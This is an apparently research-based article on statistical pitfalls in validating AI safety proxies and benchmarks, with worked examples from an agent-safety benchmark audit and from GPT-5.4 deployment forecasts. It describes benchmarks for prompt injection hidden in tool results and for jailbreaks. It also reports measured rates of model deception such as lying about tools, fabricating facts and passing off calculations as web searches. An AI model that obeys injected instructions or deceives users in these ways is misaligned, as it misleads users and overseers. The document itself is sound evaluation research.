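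These intervals apply to a proxy that the developer chose in advance. In practice a developer may try many and report the best. With seven models, a correlation passes the usual 5 percent significance test if it is above 0.75 or below −0.75. A worthless proxy passes one time in twenty. If the developer tries 20 independent, worthless proxies, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

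If a developer tries 20 worthless proxies on seven models, the strongest correlation will be at least 0.79 in size half the time. A reported correlation of 0.8 from seven models therefore means little unless the reader knows how many proxies the developer tried. With 20 models, the strongest of 20 such correlations is typically only about 0.47.

The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 proxies, each test must pass at 0.25 percent, which requires a correlation of about 0.93 for seven models. This is stricter than necessary if the proxies overlap, as safety benchmarks often do, because 20 similar proxies offer fewer chances of a lucky result than 20 independent ones. But developers can also run extra tests without noticing, because each benchmark may have several scoring rules, and each score can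 be analyzed raw or as a logarithm, with or without a few awkward models.

### Models from the same developer

All of these calculations treat each model as separate evidence. Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, and some are light modifications of others, so a second model from the same developer may add very little evidence.

*PhyloLM* (2024) measures how closely language models are related by treating prompts as genes and the opening characters of a model's answers as variants of those genes. The resulting distances predicted on average 48 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, even though the test left out one family of models at a time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that, among 38 models, those that appear to generate their answers in similar ways are more likely to fail together.

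In the extreme case, 18 models from six developers could be three near-copies of each of six models. Treating all 18 as independent would give a correlation of 0.8 a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.92, but with only six distinct models the interval should be −0.03 to 0.98. Real panels fall between full independence and near-duplication.

Leave-one-out also fails when some models are near-copies of others. Suppose the developer of the seven invented models releases a minor update of the seventh, with the same proxy scores and the same 10 incidents per 100,000 replies. The update adds no new information about either proxy. But when the developer now leaves out the seventh model, the update is still in the data and keeps the fitted line close to the seventh model's point. On proxy A, the seventh model's held-out error falls from 11.3 to 0.2, and its Cook's distance from 80 to 0.02.

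| Root-mean-square held-out error | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Original seven models, leaving out one at a time | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Eight models, leaving out one at a time | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Eight models, leaving out both versions of the seventh together | 5.7 | 3.2 |

The update reverses the choice of proxy, and leaving out both versions together restores the original choice. Penn State describes the same problem in data on 112 American hospitals, two of which had unusually long patient stays. When either hospital was removed, the other still pulled the fitted line, so the usual check, which removes one point at a time, flagged neither. Carnegie Mellon notes that there are too many possible groups of points to try them all, so the analyst has to think about which points belong together.

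An obvious way to group AI models is by developer. To leave out one developer at a time, analysts fit the line without that developer's models, use it to forecast the results of all the omitted models, and repeat this for every developer. They can also recompute a correlation without each developer in turn to see whether it depends on one of them.

This test best suits an outside auditor who wants to apply a proxy to a company that wasn't in the panel. It may be too harsh for a developer forecasting its own next release, because the earlier versions are legitimate evidence about the next one. It can also be too lenient, since different companies may train on much of the same web text or on answers from each other's models.

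### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reported how much a correlation between safety benchmarks can change as a panel grows. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. Their panel had up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organizations, and they ran four benchmarks with the official code and scoring:

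- R-Judge shows a model 571 records of agents' past actions and asks whether each is unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools. The audit used 300 cases.
- AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks, here 44 of them. Its safety score is one minus the average share of each task that the agent completed.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models completed it.

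Eighteen models had usable results on the first three benchmarks. On an early panel of seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off against each other. The Spearman correlation between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity (the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe) was −0.64 on those seven models, but +0.02 on all 18.

The early correlation came from only seven models, so it was weaker evidence than it looked. Fisher's formula, which is only approximate for rank correlations, gives an interval from −0.94 to +0.22, which includes zero. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models and found a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of them. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would show a correlation that strong about as often.

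The +0.02 estimate is also imprecise. When Wang and colleagues left out one organization at a time, it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, and the approximate interval for 18 independent models is −0.45 to +0.48. The larger panel removes the evidence for a trade-off, but a moderate positive or negative relation remains possible.

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell even further, from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. If the nine were a random sample, the interval around 0.85 would run from about 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes 0.16. But developers' models are never a random sample, and people tend to notice an early correlation because it is strong, so such an interval is too optimistic. Some correlations were more stable. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71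 with MMLU, which stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever organization's models were left out. General capability may influence both scores.

The choice of metric mattered as much as the choice of models. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, adjusting for scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On the same 18 models, the correlation was +0.41 using specificity, +0.19 using balanced accuracy and −0.46 using recall, the share of unsafe records that a model catches. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but a researcher who reported only one could have suggested either a positive or a negative relationship. On 25 models, the correlation using specificity fell to +0.23, below the minimum of 0.30 that Wang and colleagues had set for continuing with it.

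Models from the same organization also tended to be similar in their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Among the seven organizations with at least three models, the organization accounted for roughly 57 percent of the differences in this resistance, after the same kind of adjustment. The strongest adjusted correlation in the audit, +0.72 on 19 models, was between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. A test that counted every model separately gave a p-value of 0.0005, but resampling whole organizations gave an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Two other models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would have included zero. The relation is plausible, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

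Missing answers were also a problem for InjecAgent. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer in only 116 of 300 cases and resisted the hidden instructions in 32 percent of those. Its score over all 300 could range from 12 to 74 percent, depending on how one counts the invalid answers.

More models can't repair a badly designed score. R-Judge's main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe records, 301/571 = 0.527. Its F1 is

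2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

The constant answer's F1 score is higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 97 percent of the safe records, yet its F1 was only 0.702. The constant answer's balanced accuracy is only 0.5, no better than guessing, so Wang and colleagues advise against relying on F1 alone.

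All these analyses are exploratory. The researchers planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, and they ran each model only once per benchmark.

### Should safety benchmarks agree?

Li and colleagues had already found little agreement in May 2026, using newer models. They summarized their four benchmarks with Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings. If m benchmarks rank n models, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of the models' rank totals from their average, then without ties

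W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For m unrelated rankings it averages 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues reported W = 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results, so the benchmarks agreed less than unrelated rankings do on average. The exact value depends on how ties are treated. Giving tied models their average rank and applying the standard tie correction to the published scores yields about 0.19, still below 0.25.

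The reversals in ranking were large. Grok 4.20, the worst model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, was the safest on AgentDojo, where 40 percent of attacks succeeded against it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate on ODCV-Bench, 12 percent, but every AgentDojo attack succeeded against it. Noise within the benchmarks probably isn't the main reason, because the models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces, and Wang and colleagues found in their audit that random halves of the same benchmark agreed closely.

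Li and colleagues compared four benchmarks in pairs and found the strongest relation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. It was negative, with a raw p-value of 0.016, but was no longer significant after they corrected for testing all six pairs.

The benchmarks in these two studies test different behaviors, such as recognizing danger in a record, resisting a hidden instruction, refusing a criminal request and respecting rules under pressure, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. For this reason, Wang and colleagues expected the benchmarks to disagree, and they state that the disagreement invalidates none of them. But because the benchmarks disagree, a developer can't use a good score on one as evidence about the others, or treat any of them as a general measure of safety. Neither study compared the benchmarks with production rates, so neither can show which benchmark is the best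 proxy for harm in use.

Disagreement between two benchmarks for the same behavior would be more damaging. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test resistance to hidden instructions, but neither study could compare them properly. Wang and colleagues had AgentDojo results for only five models. Li and colleagues had both scores for twelve models, but ten of those had an attack success rate of zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranked the twelve. A useful comparison would need more models, and attacks hard enough to resist that the models' scores differ.

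## How to measure held-out prediction error, and how it can mislead

A developer can compute a correlation from the proxy scores and the outcomes alone. Measuring held-out prediction error also requires deciding which models to hold out, how to convert scores into forecasts and how to measure the forecasts' errors. Any of these decisions can change which proxy ranks best, so the developer should make them before looking at the results.

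### The procedure

1. Define the outcome, including the classifier that counts incidents and the period it covers. List every candidate proxy with its scoring rule and scale.
2. Decide which models to hold out.
3. Fit the conversion line for each proxy on the remaining models only. To imitate a real forecast, these should all be earlier releases.
4. Choose the best proxy using those same remaining models.
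5. Forecast the held-out model's outcome with that proxy and its line.
6. Score the forecast against the actual outcome.
7. Score a baseline forecast in the same way.
8. Repeat for the other held-out models, and publish every forecast next to its outcome.

The last step is necessary because two panels can have nearly the same average error when one contains only harmless scatter and the other contains one dangerous exception, as in Anscombe's quartet. A developer can also publicly preregister the first few choices, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4.

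The idea of testing predictions on held-out data goes back at least to *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974), which describes a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the data without looking at it, analyzes the rest without restraint, and then tests the result on the part set aside. Stone preferred to call this "assessment" because "validation" had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

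### Which models to hold out

Suppose two companies, X and Y, take turns releasing models until each has released three. The production rates are 1, 1 and 2 times the proxy's readings for X's models, in order of release, and 8, 8 and 16 times the readings for Y's. The forecasting rule multiplies each new reading by the geometric mean of these ratios in the fitting data.

| Split | Question it answers | Typical miss |
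|---|---|---|
| Leave out one model at random | How well can we predict another model from the same mix of companies and dates? | Factor of 3.7 |
| Leave out one developer | How well can we predict a model from a company outside the panel? | Factor of 8.2 |
| Forward in time, within each company | How well can a company predict its own next release? | Factor of 2 |

All three rows use the same proxy and panel. An outside auditor who relied on the 3.7 would be too confident about a third company, and a developer who relied on it to forecast its own next model would be too pessimistic. The random split also uses X's third model to "forecast" its first, which nobody could have done at the time.

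The forward split is closest to a release decision. Both of its forecasts are too low, because the correction factor doubled with each company's latest release. The typical miss does not show that both errors are in the same direction. However, the split gives only two forecasts, since each company's first two models are used in the fit.

The data used to build a predictor and the data used to test it can come from different periods without anyone planning it. Stone mentions criminological studies in which several years separated the two samples.

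### Choosing the proxy inside the loop

Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. Imagine 20 worthless proxies that predict by coin flip whether each new model will misbehave more than the last. After six releases, the probability that at least one proxy has been right five or six times is

1 − (57/64)²⁰ = 0.90

A developer who picked that proxy and reported its record would claim an accuracy of at least 83 percent. Nested cross-validation avoids this overestimate. The developer leaves out one release, picks the proxy with the best record on the other five, and checks that proxy's prediction for the release left out. Its record on the five does not help predict the next coin flip, so the prediction is right half the time. Repeating this for all six releases gives an expected accuracy of 50 percent, which is correct.

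When proxies need fitted lines, measuring held-out error takes two loops. The inner loop runs leave-one-out on the fitting models to choose a proxy, and the outer loop tests that choice on a model the inner loop never used. Stone called this a "two-deep" analysis. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the same procedure is now called nested cross-validation.

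Varma and Simon (2006) measured the optimism on simulated gene data in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. Each data set had 40 samples in two groups, with 6,000 measurements per sample. The measurements were all noise, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50 percent. They tried many values for one classifier setting and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8 percent and was below 30 percent in 18.5 percent of the data sets. The estimate from nested cross-validation averaged 54.2 percent, which was slightly too high because each round trained on 39 samples instead of 40.

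The effect is usually smaller on real data, but it is consistent. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a classifier on 13 benchmark data sets, either once on all the data or afresh within each round. Tuning once gave a lower error estimate on all 13. The largest gap was 1.2 percentage points, although the classifier had only two settings to tune. The gap was often about as large as the difference between competing learning methods.

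Choosing from a long list of proxies is probably riskier than tuning a setting. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) found in simulations that selecting variables using all the data, including the test data, added considerably more bias than tuning settings that way. The paper also reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size, as one would expect if many of them had made this kind of mistake.

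Everything the developer chooses by looking at results belongs in the inner loop, including whether to use raw scores or logarithms and whether to drop an awkward model. The nested error then describes the whole procedure rather than any one proxy, since the inner loop may choose different proxies in different rounds. If the choice changes often, the panel is too small to identify a best proxy.

### How to score a miss

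Four scores are common: squared error, absolute error, multiplicative error and binomial log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed incidents were under the forecast. If a developer forecasts a rate p and then finds K incidents in N replies, the negative log-likelihood is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

plus a constant that is the same for every forecast. Lower values are better, and the minimum is at p = K/N.

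These scores can rank the same forecasts differently. In this example, a new model gives 100,000 replies, with 1,000 cases of a common misbehavior and 2 of a rare one.

| | Forecast C | Forecast D |
|---|---|---|
| Common misbehavior (actual: 1,000) | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Rare misbehavior (actual: 2) | 2 | 10 |
| Mean absolute error | 150 | 4 |
| Root-mean-square error | 212 | 5.7 |
| Mean multiplicative error | 1.15 | 3.0 |
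| Mean negative log-likelihood, above its minimum | 19 | 2.4 |

C does better on multiplicative error, and D does better on the other three scores. Log-likelihood penalizes C heavily because 1,000 incidents are very strong evidence against a forecast of 1,300, while 2 incidents are weaker evidence against a forecast of 10. It measures how clearly the data contradict a forecast, so with ten times as many replies at the same rates, both penalties would be ten times as large. Under multiplicative error, being off by a factor of five counts the same at any rate. If the rare misbehavior is helping someone plan an assault, a safety team would probably choose C.

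The scores also differ in how they treat overestimates and underestimates. If the actual count is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 have the same multiplicative error, but 5 does better on the other three scores. A developer who worries more about underestimates should penalize them more heavily.

Absolute error can reward a developer for predicting that a rare misbehavior never happens. Suppose a misbehavior occurs once in 200,000 replies on average and the developer checks 100,000. The expected number of incidents is 0.5, and 61 percent of such samples contain none. Forecasting the true rate gives an average absolute error of 0.61, while forecasting zero gives 0.50. Under squared error, the true rate scores better, with an average of 0.50 against 0.75 for zero. Log-likelihood gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if even one incident occurs.

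Stone saw no very good reason to choose and assess a predictor with the same score, though he thought the score for assessment should be fixed. For example, a developer could choose proxies by log-likelihood and report multiplicative error because colleagues find it easier to interpret.

### Rates with no observed incidents

A sample without incidents doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the developer uses zero as a forecast anyway, the multiplicative error is undefined or infinite, and a single such category ruins the average. Williams and colleagues therefore smooth every rate before taking ratios, using a rule named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys:

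smoothed rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

Adding 0.5 to each incident count turns zero incidents in 100,000 replies into a smoothed rate of 0.5 per 100,000. If the released model then has 4 incidents in 100,000 replies, its smoothed rate is 4.5 per 100,000, and the multiplicative error is 4.5 / 0.5 = 9.

The multiplicative error depends on the sample size. A developer who tested only 10,000 replies and found nothing would get a smoothed forecast of 5 per 100,000 and a multiplicative error of 1.1. This smaller test scores better even though it provides less information. Developers should therefore publish raw counts alongside smoothed rates. Williams and colleagues used log-likelihood with the raw outcome counts for their main hypothesis tests and multiplicative error for description.

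### Baselines in practice

The baseline should use only information available at the time of the forecast. For a developer's next release, the natural choice is the previous model's rate. An outside auditor usually doesn't know that rate and might use the average of other companies' published figures. A third option is the evaluation the developer already runs, since a new proxy should improve on it enough to be worth the added effort.

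When successive models behave alike, using the previous model's rate as the prediction can be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a better log-likelihood than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories of misbehavior, but their average log-likelihood was no better. A few large losses can cancel many small wins, so a developer should report both the average and the number of categories in which the forecasts beat the baseline. Because this baseline never predicts a change, a proxy that only ties with it on average may still be worth having if it does better when rates change.

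### The case against held-out error

With few models, held-out error is very noisy. Suppose a proxy's typical miss on seven models is 0.30 log10 units, a factor of two. If the seven misses were independent and normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the true typical miss would run from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 4.1. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) note that cross-validation has little bias but is often highly variable. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance is at least as important as low bias when choosing between candidates, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be low partly by chance.

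Even that interval is too narrow. The prediction errors aren't independent, because each model's data are used to fit the lines that forecast the others. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 variables. Standard 90 percent intervals from cross-validation missed the true error 31 percent of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve 90 percent coverage.

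Bates and colleagues also proved that, for a least-squares line with normally distributed noise of constant size, the cross-validated error and the line's true error are statistically independent given the proxy scores. This is surprising because most developers would take cross-validation as an estimate of the error of the line they have just fitted. The errors are independent because the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the true error depends only on the fitted slope and intercept, and in this setting chance variations in the residuals are unrelated to those in the slope and intercept.

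Cross-validation estimates how well a method performs on average over many panels that have the same proxy scores and underlying relation but different random noise in the outcomes. If two developers have such panels, the first developer's line might happen to be far too steep. The first developer's cross-validated error would not reveal this, and the second developer's would be just as good an estimate of how badly the first developer's line will predict.

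That average is still useful for choosing a proxy, because the choice is between methods. Bates and colleagues cite earlier work showing that comparing two predictors is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of either. The gap between the average line and the developer's own line shrinks as the panel grows. With seven models, errors in the slope and intercept increase the expected squared error by an average of 2/7, or 29 percent, for new models with the same proxy scores as the panel. The increase is larger for a model whose proxy score is outside the panel's range.

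A single model can dominate held-out error as easily as it can dominate a correlation. In the opening panel of seven models, the seventh accounts for 81 percent of proxy B's total squared error and 96 percent of proxy A's. Using absolute error instead of squared error reduces this dependence on one model but doesn't remove it.

The size of an error also means little without the spread of the outcomes. Predictions that are typically off by 0.30 log10 units are excellent if production rates differ by factors of a hundred, but nearly useless if they differ by a factor of two. Dividing by the baseline's error solves this, but the resulting held-out R² depends on the range of the panel, as correlation does. Developers should report both the error in log10 units and the comparison with the baseline.

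The most serious limitation is that no split can hold out a kind of model that the panel doesn't contain. If every past model was a chatbot, no split can show how well a proxy will predict the behavior of the first agent that edits files and sends emails on its own. A low held-out error may even do harm by making the forecast for that agent look better tested than it is.

### Correlation with generalization and the choice of a model

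*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, September 2026) shows both criteria failing on real data. The researchers trained neural networks on biology problems and asked which measurement best identified the network that would do well in deployment. They were choosing between networks, not safety proxies, but the problem is similar because the measurement has to stand in for an outcome that is not yet available.

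The problems were predicting how easily drugs pass through intestinal cells (Caco2), how readily molecules dissolve in fat (Lipophilicity), how well altered proteins function (Amylase and Hydrophobic Core), and how cancer cells respond to drugs (GDSC2). The deployment data usually differed from the training data by design. Some deployment sets contained drugs, or molecules with chemical cores, that were absent from the training data. Amylase split the proteins by where they were altered, and in Hydrophobic Core every protein in deployment functioned better than any in training.

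For each run, Nagarsekar and colleagues trained 48 networks with different settings. One selection method chose the network with the lowest validation error, which is the error on held-out data from the development stage. Another used a proxy computed from the activity of the network's internal units on training data, with low activity counting as good. A third used the sharpest curvature of the training error, with lower values counting as better because many researchers expect flatter solutions to generalize better. They repeated each comparison 20 or 30 times with new networks.

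The activity proxy correlated with generalization on most tasks. After adjustment for learning rate and network size, its rank correlation with the generalization gap (deployment error minus training error) was 0.56 on Amylase, between 0.16 and 0.35 on Caco2 and Lipophilicity, about zero on GDSC2, and −0.30 on Hydrophobic Core.

Despite that correlation, the proxy was not a reliable way to choose between networks. The table gives median squared errors in deployment, excluding networks in which most units had stopped responding. The first column of numbers shows how closely the networks' ranking by validation error matched their ranking in deployment.

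| Task | Rank correlation of validation and deployment error | Chosen by validation | Chosen by activity proxy | Random choice | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, unfamiliar chemical cores | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| GDSC2, new drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Amylase | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core | −0.10 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 20.6 |

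On Lipophilicity, validation error was a good guide even though the molecules in deployment were unfamiliar. On the protein tasks, choosing a network by validation error was hardly better than choosing at random, or worse, although much better networks were available. Validation error fails as a guide when the change in the data alters which network is best, and harder deployment data alone need not do that. When Nagarsekar and colleagues deliberately moved difficult GDSC2 examples into the deployment set, the rank correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one run and 0.71 in another, because the same examples were hard for all the networks.

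The proxy didn't help where validation failed. Across the four comparisons planned in advance, it beat validation significantly only on Amylase, where it won all 20 runs. The network it typically selected there had 99.8 percent of its internal units inactive and gave nearly the same answer for every protein, which happened to produce a low squared error in deployment. With such networks removed, the proxy's advantage was no longer significant. On Hydrophobic Core, combining the proxy with validation error made the selection worse in 22 of 30 runs.

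A proxy can predict the generalization gap perfectly and still lead to the wrong choice of network, because deployment error is training error plus the gap. Suppose one network has a training error of 0.2 and a gap of 0.5, and another has a training error of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3. Choosing the network with the smaller predicted gap would select the second, whose deployment error is 0.9, over the first, whose deployment error is 0.7. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) reports a related problem in image classifiers. Some measures correlated well with generalization on average, but when the networks differed only in learning rate, many measures ranked them at about chance level or worse.

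These experiments used small networks on biological data, and Nagarsekar and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to large pretrained models. Their advice to check for collapsed networks still applies, by analogy, to safety forecasts. If most models in a panel misbehave at similar rates, a proxy that gives nearly the same forecast for every model can have a low held-out error. A developer will notice the problem only by comparing the proxy with the average-outcome baseline or by looking at the forecasts themselves.

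## A test on real usage: forecasting GPT-5.4's misbehavior

OpenAI has published safety forecasts for GPT-5.4 alongside the rates it measured after release, which developers rarely do. Williams and colleagues list the forecast and measured rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior, so anyone can recalculate the correlation and the errors from the same data. Judging the method by its correlation leads to a different conclusion than judging it by its errors.

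### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In a method they call deployment simulation, the researchers randomly sample real conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 then checks each reply for every kind of misbehavior, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to a sample of the new model's real conversations.

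Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as hate, harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception. "Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. "Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates it isn't.

The data come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues used only conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the production rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The method produces a single reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments,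 simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study compares the simulation with two baselines. One is the previous model's production rate, which for GPT-5.4 is the rate for GPT-5.2. The other is Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test on deliberately hard prompts, which covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories.

### Registered forecasts and later corrections

The researchers first registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses these new forecasts, which the researchers made after the release but before seeing the results.

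After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes. One was a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts baseline too weak. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

The main test used log-likelihood. The table's third column shows the difference between the simulation and the previous rate, summed over all 20 categories and scaled to 100,000 replies. Negative numbers mean the simulation did better.

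| Version | Wins against previous rate | Difference in negative log-likelihood | p-value | Wins against Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | +97 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 | −156 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | +65 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not significantly beat the previous rate in any version. Correcting the copied number alone moved the difference from −156 to +65, which changed the apparent winner. The simulation beat Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues caution that the final p-value of 0.047 isn't confirmatory, because they had already seen the outcomes when they corrected that baseline.

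OpenAI had also published forecasts for the eleven disallowed-content categories at release, in the model's safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies without a violation, which converts directly into incident rates. Compared with the outcomes in the later study, these forecasts were too low in ten of eleven categories, with a median multiplicative error of 1.9. The April forecasts for the same categories had a median error of 1.6. (Both medians are the author's own calculations.)

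The system card lists GPT-5.2's measured rates beside GPT-5.4's simulated ones. Comparing the two columns suggests that eight of the eleven categories would become rarer, but eight became more common, and the comparison gave the right direction for only four. For hate, the card lists 27 incidents per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and forecasts 20 for GPT-5.4, while the study found an increase from 18 to 39. Part of the disagreement arises because the card and the study report different measured rates for GPT-5.2. But if a simulation tends to underestimate rates, comparing its forecast with a measured rate will make the new model look better even when the true rate hasn't changed.

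### A correlation of 0.91 and a miss by a factor of 21

Williams and colleagues pooled the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gave 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. The Pearson correlation was 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of 1.5 and notes that the largest errors can be roughly ten times that.

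The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off calculations as web searches. The simulation predicted 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Pooling common and rare misbehaviors inflates this correlation, so the previous rate, which contains no information about the new model, is a useful check. The author's own calculations for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, using the rounded rates in the paper, show how little separates it from the simulation:

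| | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with the outcome, log scale | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| The same without calculator hacking | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Median multiplicative error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Largest multiplicative error | 21 | 5 |
| Root-mean-square error on a log scale, as a factor | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| The same without calculator hacking | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Over all 20 categories, a developer would choose the simulation for its higher correlation or the previous rate for its smaller root-mean-square error, though the difference in correlation is far too small to matter. The errors differ more because the simulation's forecasts were too low by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 1.2 for the previous rate, and correlation does not measure this bias.

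Calculator hacking is an influential point for both correlation and error. It accounts for 61 percent of the simulation's total squared error on the log scale. Without it, the simulation is clearly ahead on both.

A developer mainly wants to know what will change with the new model, but the differences between categories obscure this. Dividing each forecast and each outcome by GPT-5.2's rate before taking logarithms removes those differences. The correlation between forecast and actual changes is then only 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking (again the author's calculation). Even these figures may be somewhat high, because both changes are calculated from the same measurement of GPT-5.2, and any error in it pushes them in the same direction. The previous rate can't be scored this way as a forecast, because its predicted change is always zero.

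### Influential categories in the held-out score

The log-likelihood comparison covers 20 categories, but a few of them determine its sign. The table shows the nine most useful for understanding the result. Rates are per 100,000 replies. The last column uses the same scale as before, where negative numbers mean the simulation did better.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Difference in negative log-likelihood |
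|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +100 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +14 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | +3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1 |
| Mentioning an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | −5 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10 |
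| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97 |
| All 20 categories | | | | +65 |

Removing fabricated facts changes the total from +65 to −35, so the simulation would have won. Removing lying about tools instead raises the total to +162, a much clearer loss for the simulation. Removing only calculator hacking gives +8, close to a tie.

Fabricated facts have a large effect on the total because log-likelihood gives more weight to common misbehaviors. The simulation was wrong by a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts and 3.5 on extremism, but extremism is so rare that it hardly affects the total. The eleven disallowed-content categories together contribute less than +1. A safety team that worries most about help with violence would learn almost nothing about it from the total, although the individual forecasts are informative.

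There are reasons to doubt the labels for fabricated facts in particular. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives in that category, perhaps more for one model than for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the company's grader is known to be less precise there. It would still be a mistake to leave the category out because of the result, since someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could make an equally good case for leaving out calculator hacking. As with an influential model, it is better to report the result with and without the category, and to check a sample of the doubtful labels by hand.

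### Forecasting larger changes

The simulation predicted the direction of change best when a category's production rate changed a lot. Across the three releases, both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). Over all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. When Williams and colleagues included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right for 84 percent of the larger changes.

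Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. No model failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so the test gave a tie each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. This is a real weakness, because extremism rose almost 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but it is different from predicting a change in the wrong direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times, which is much weaker evidence for the simulation than the overall 92 against 54 percent.

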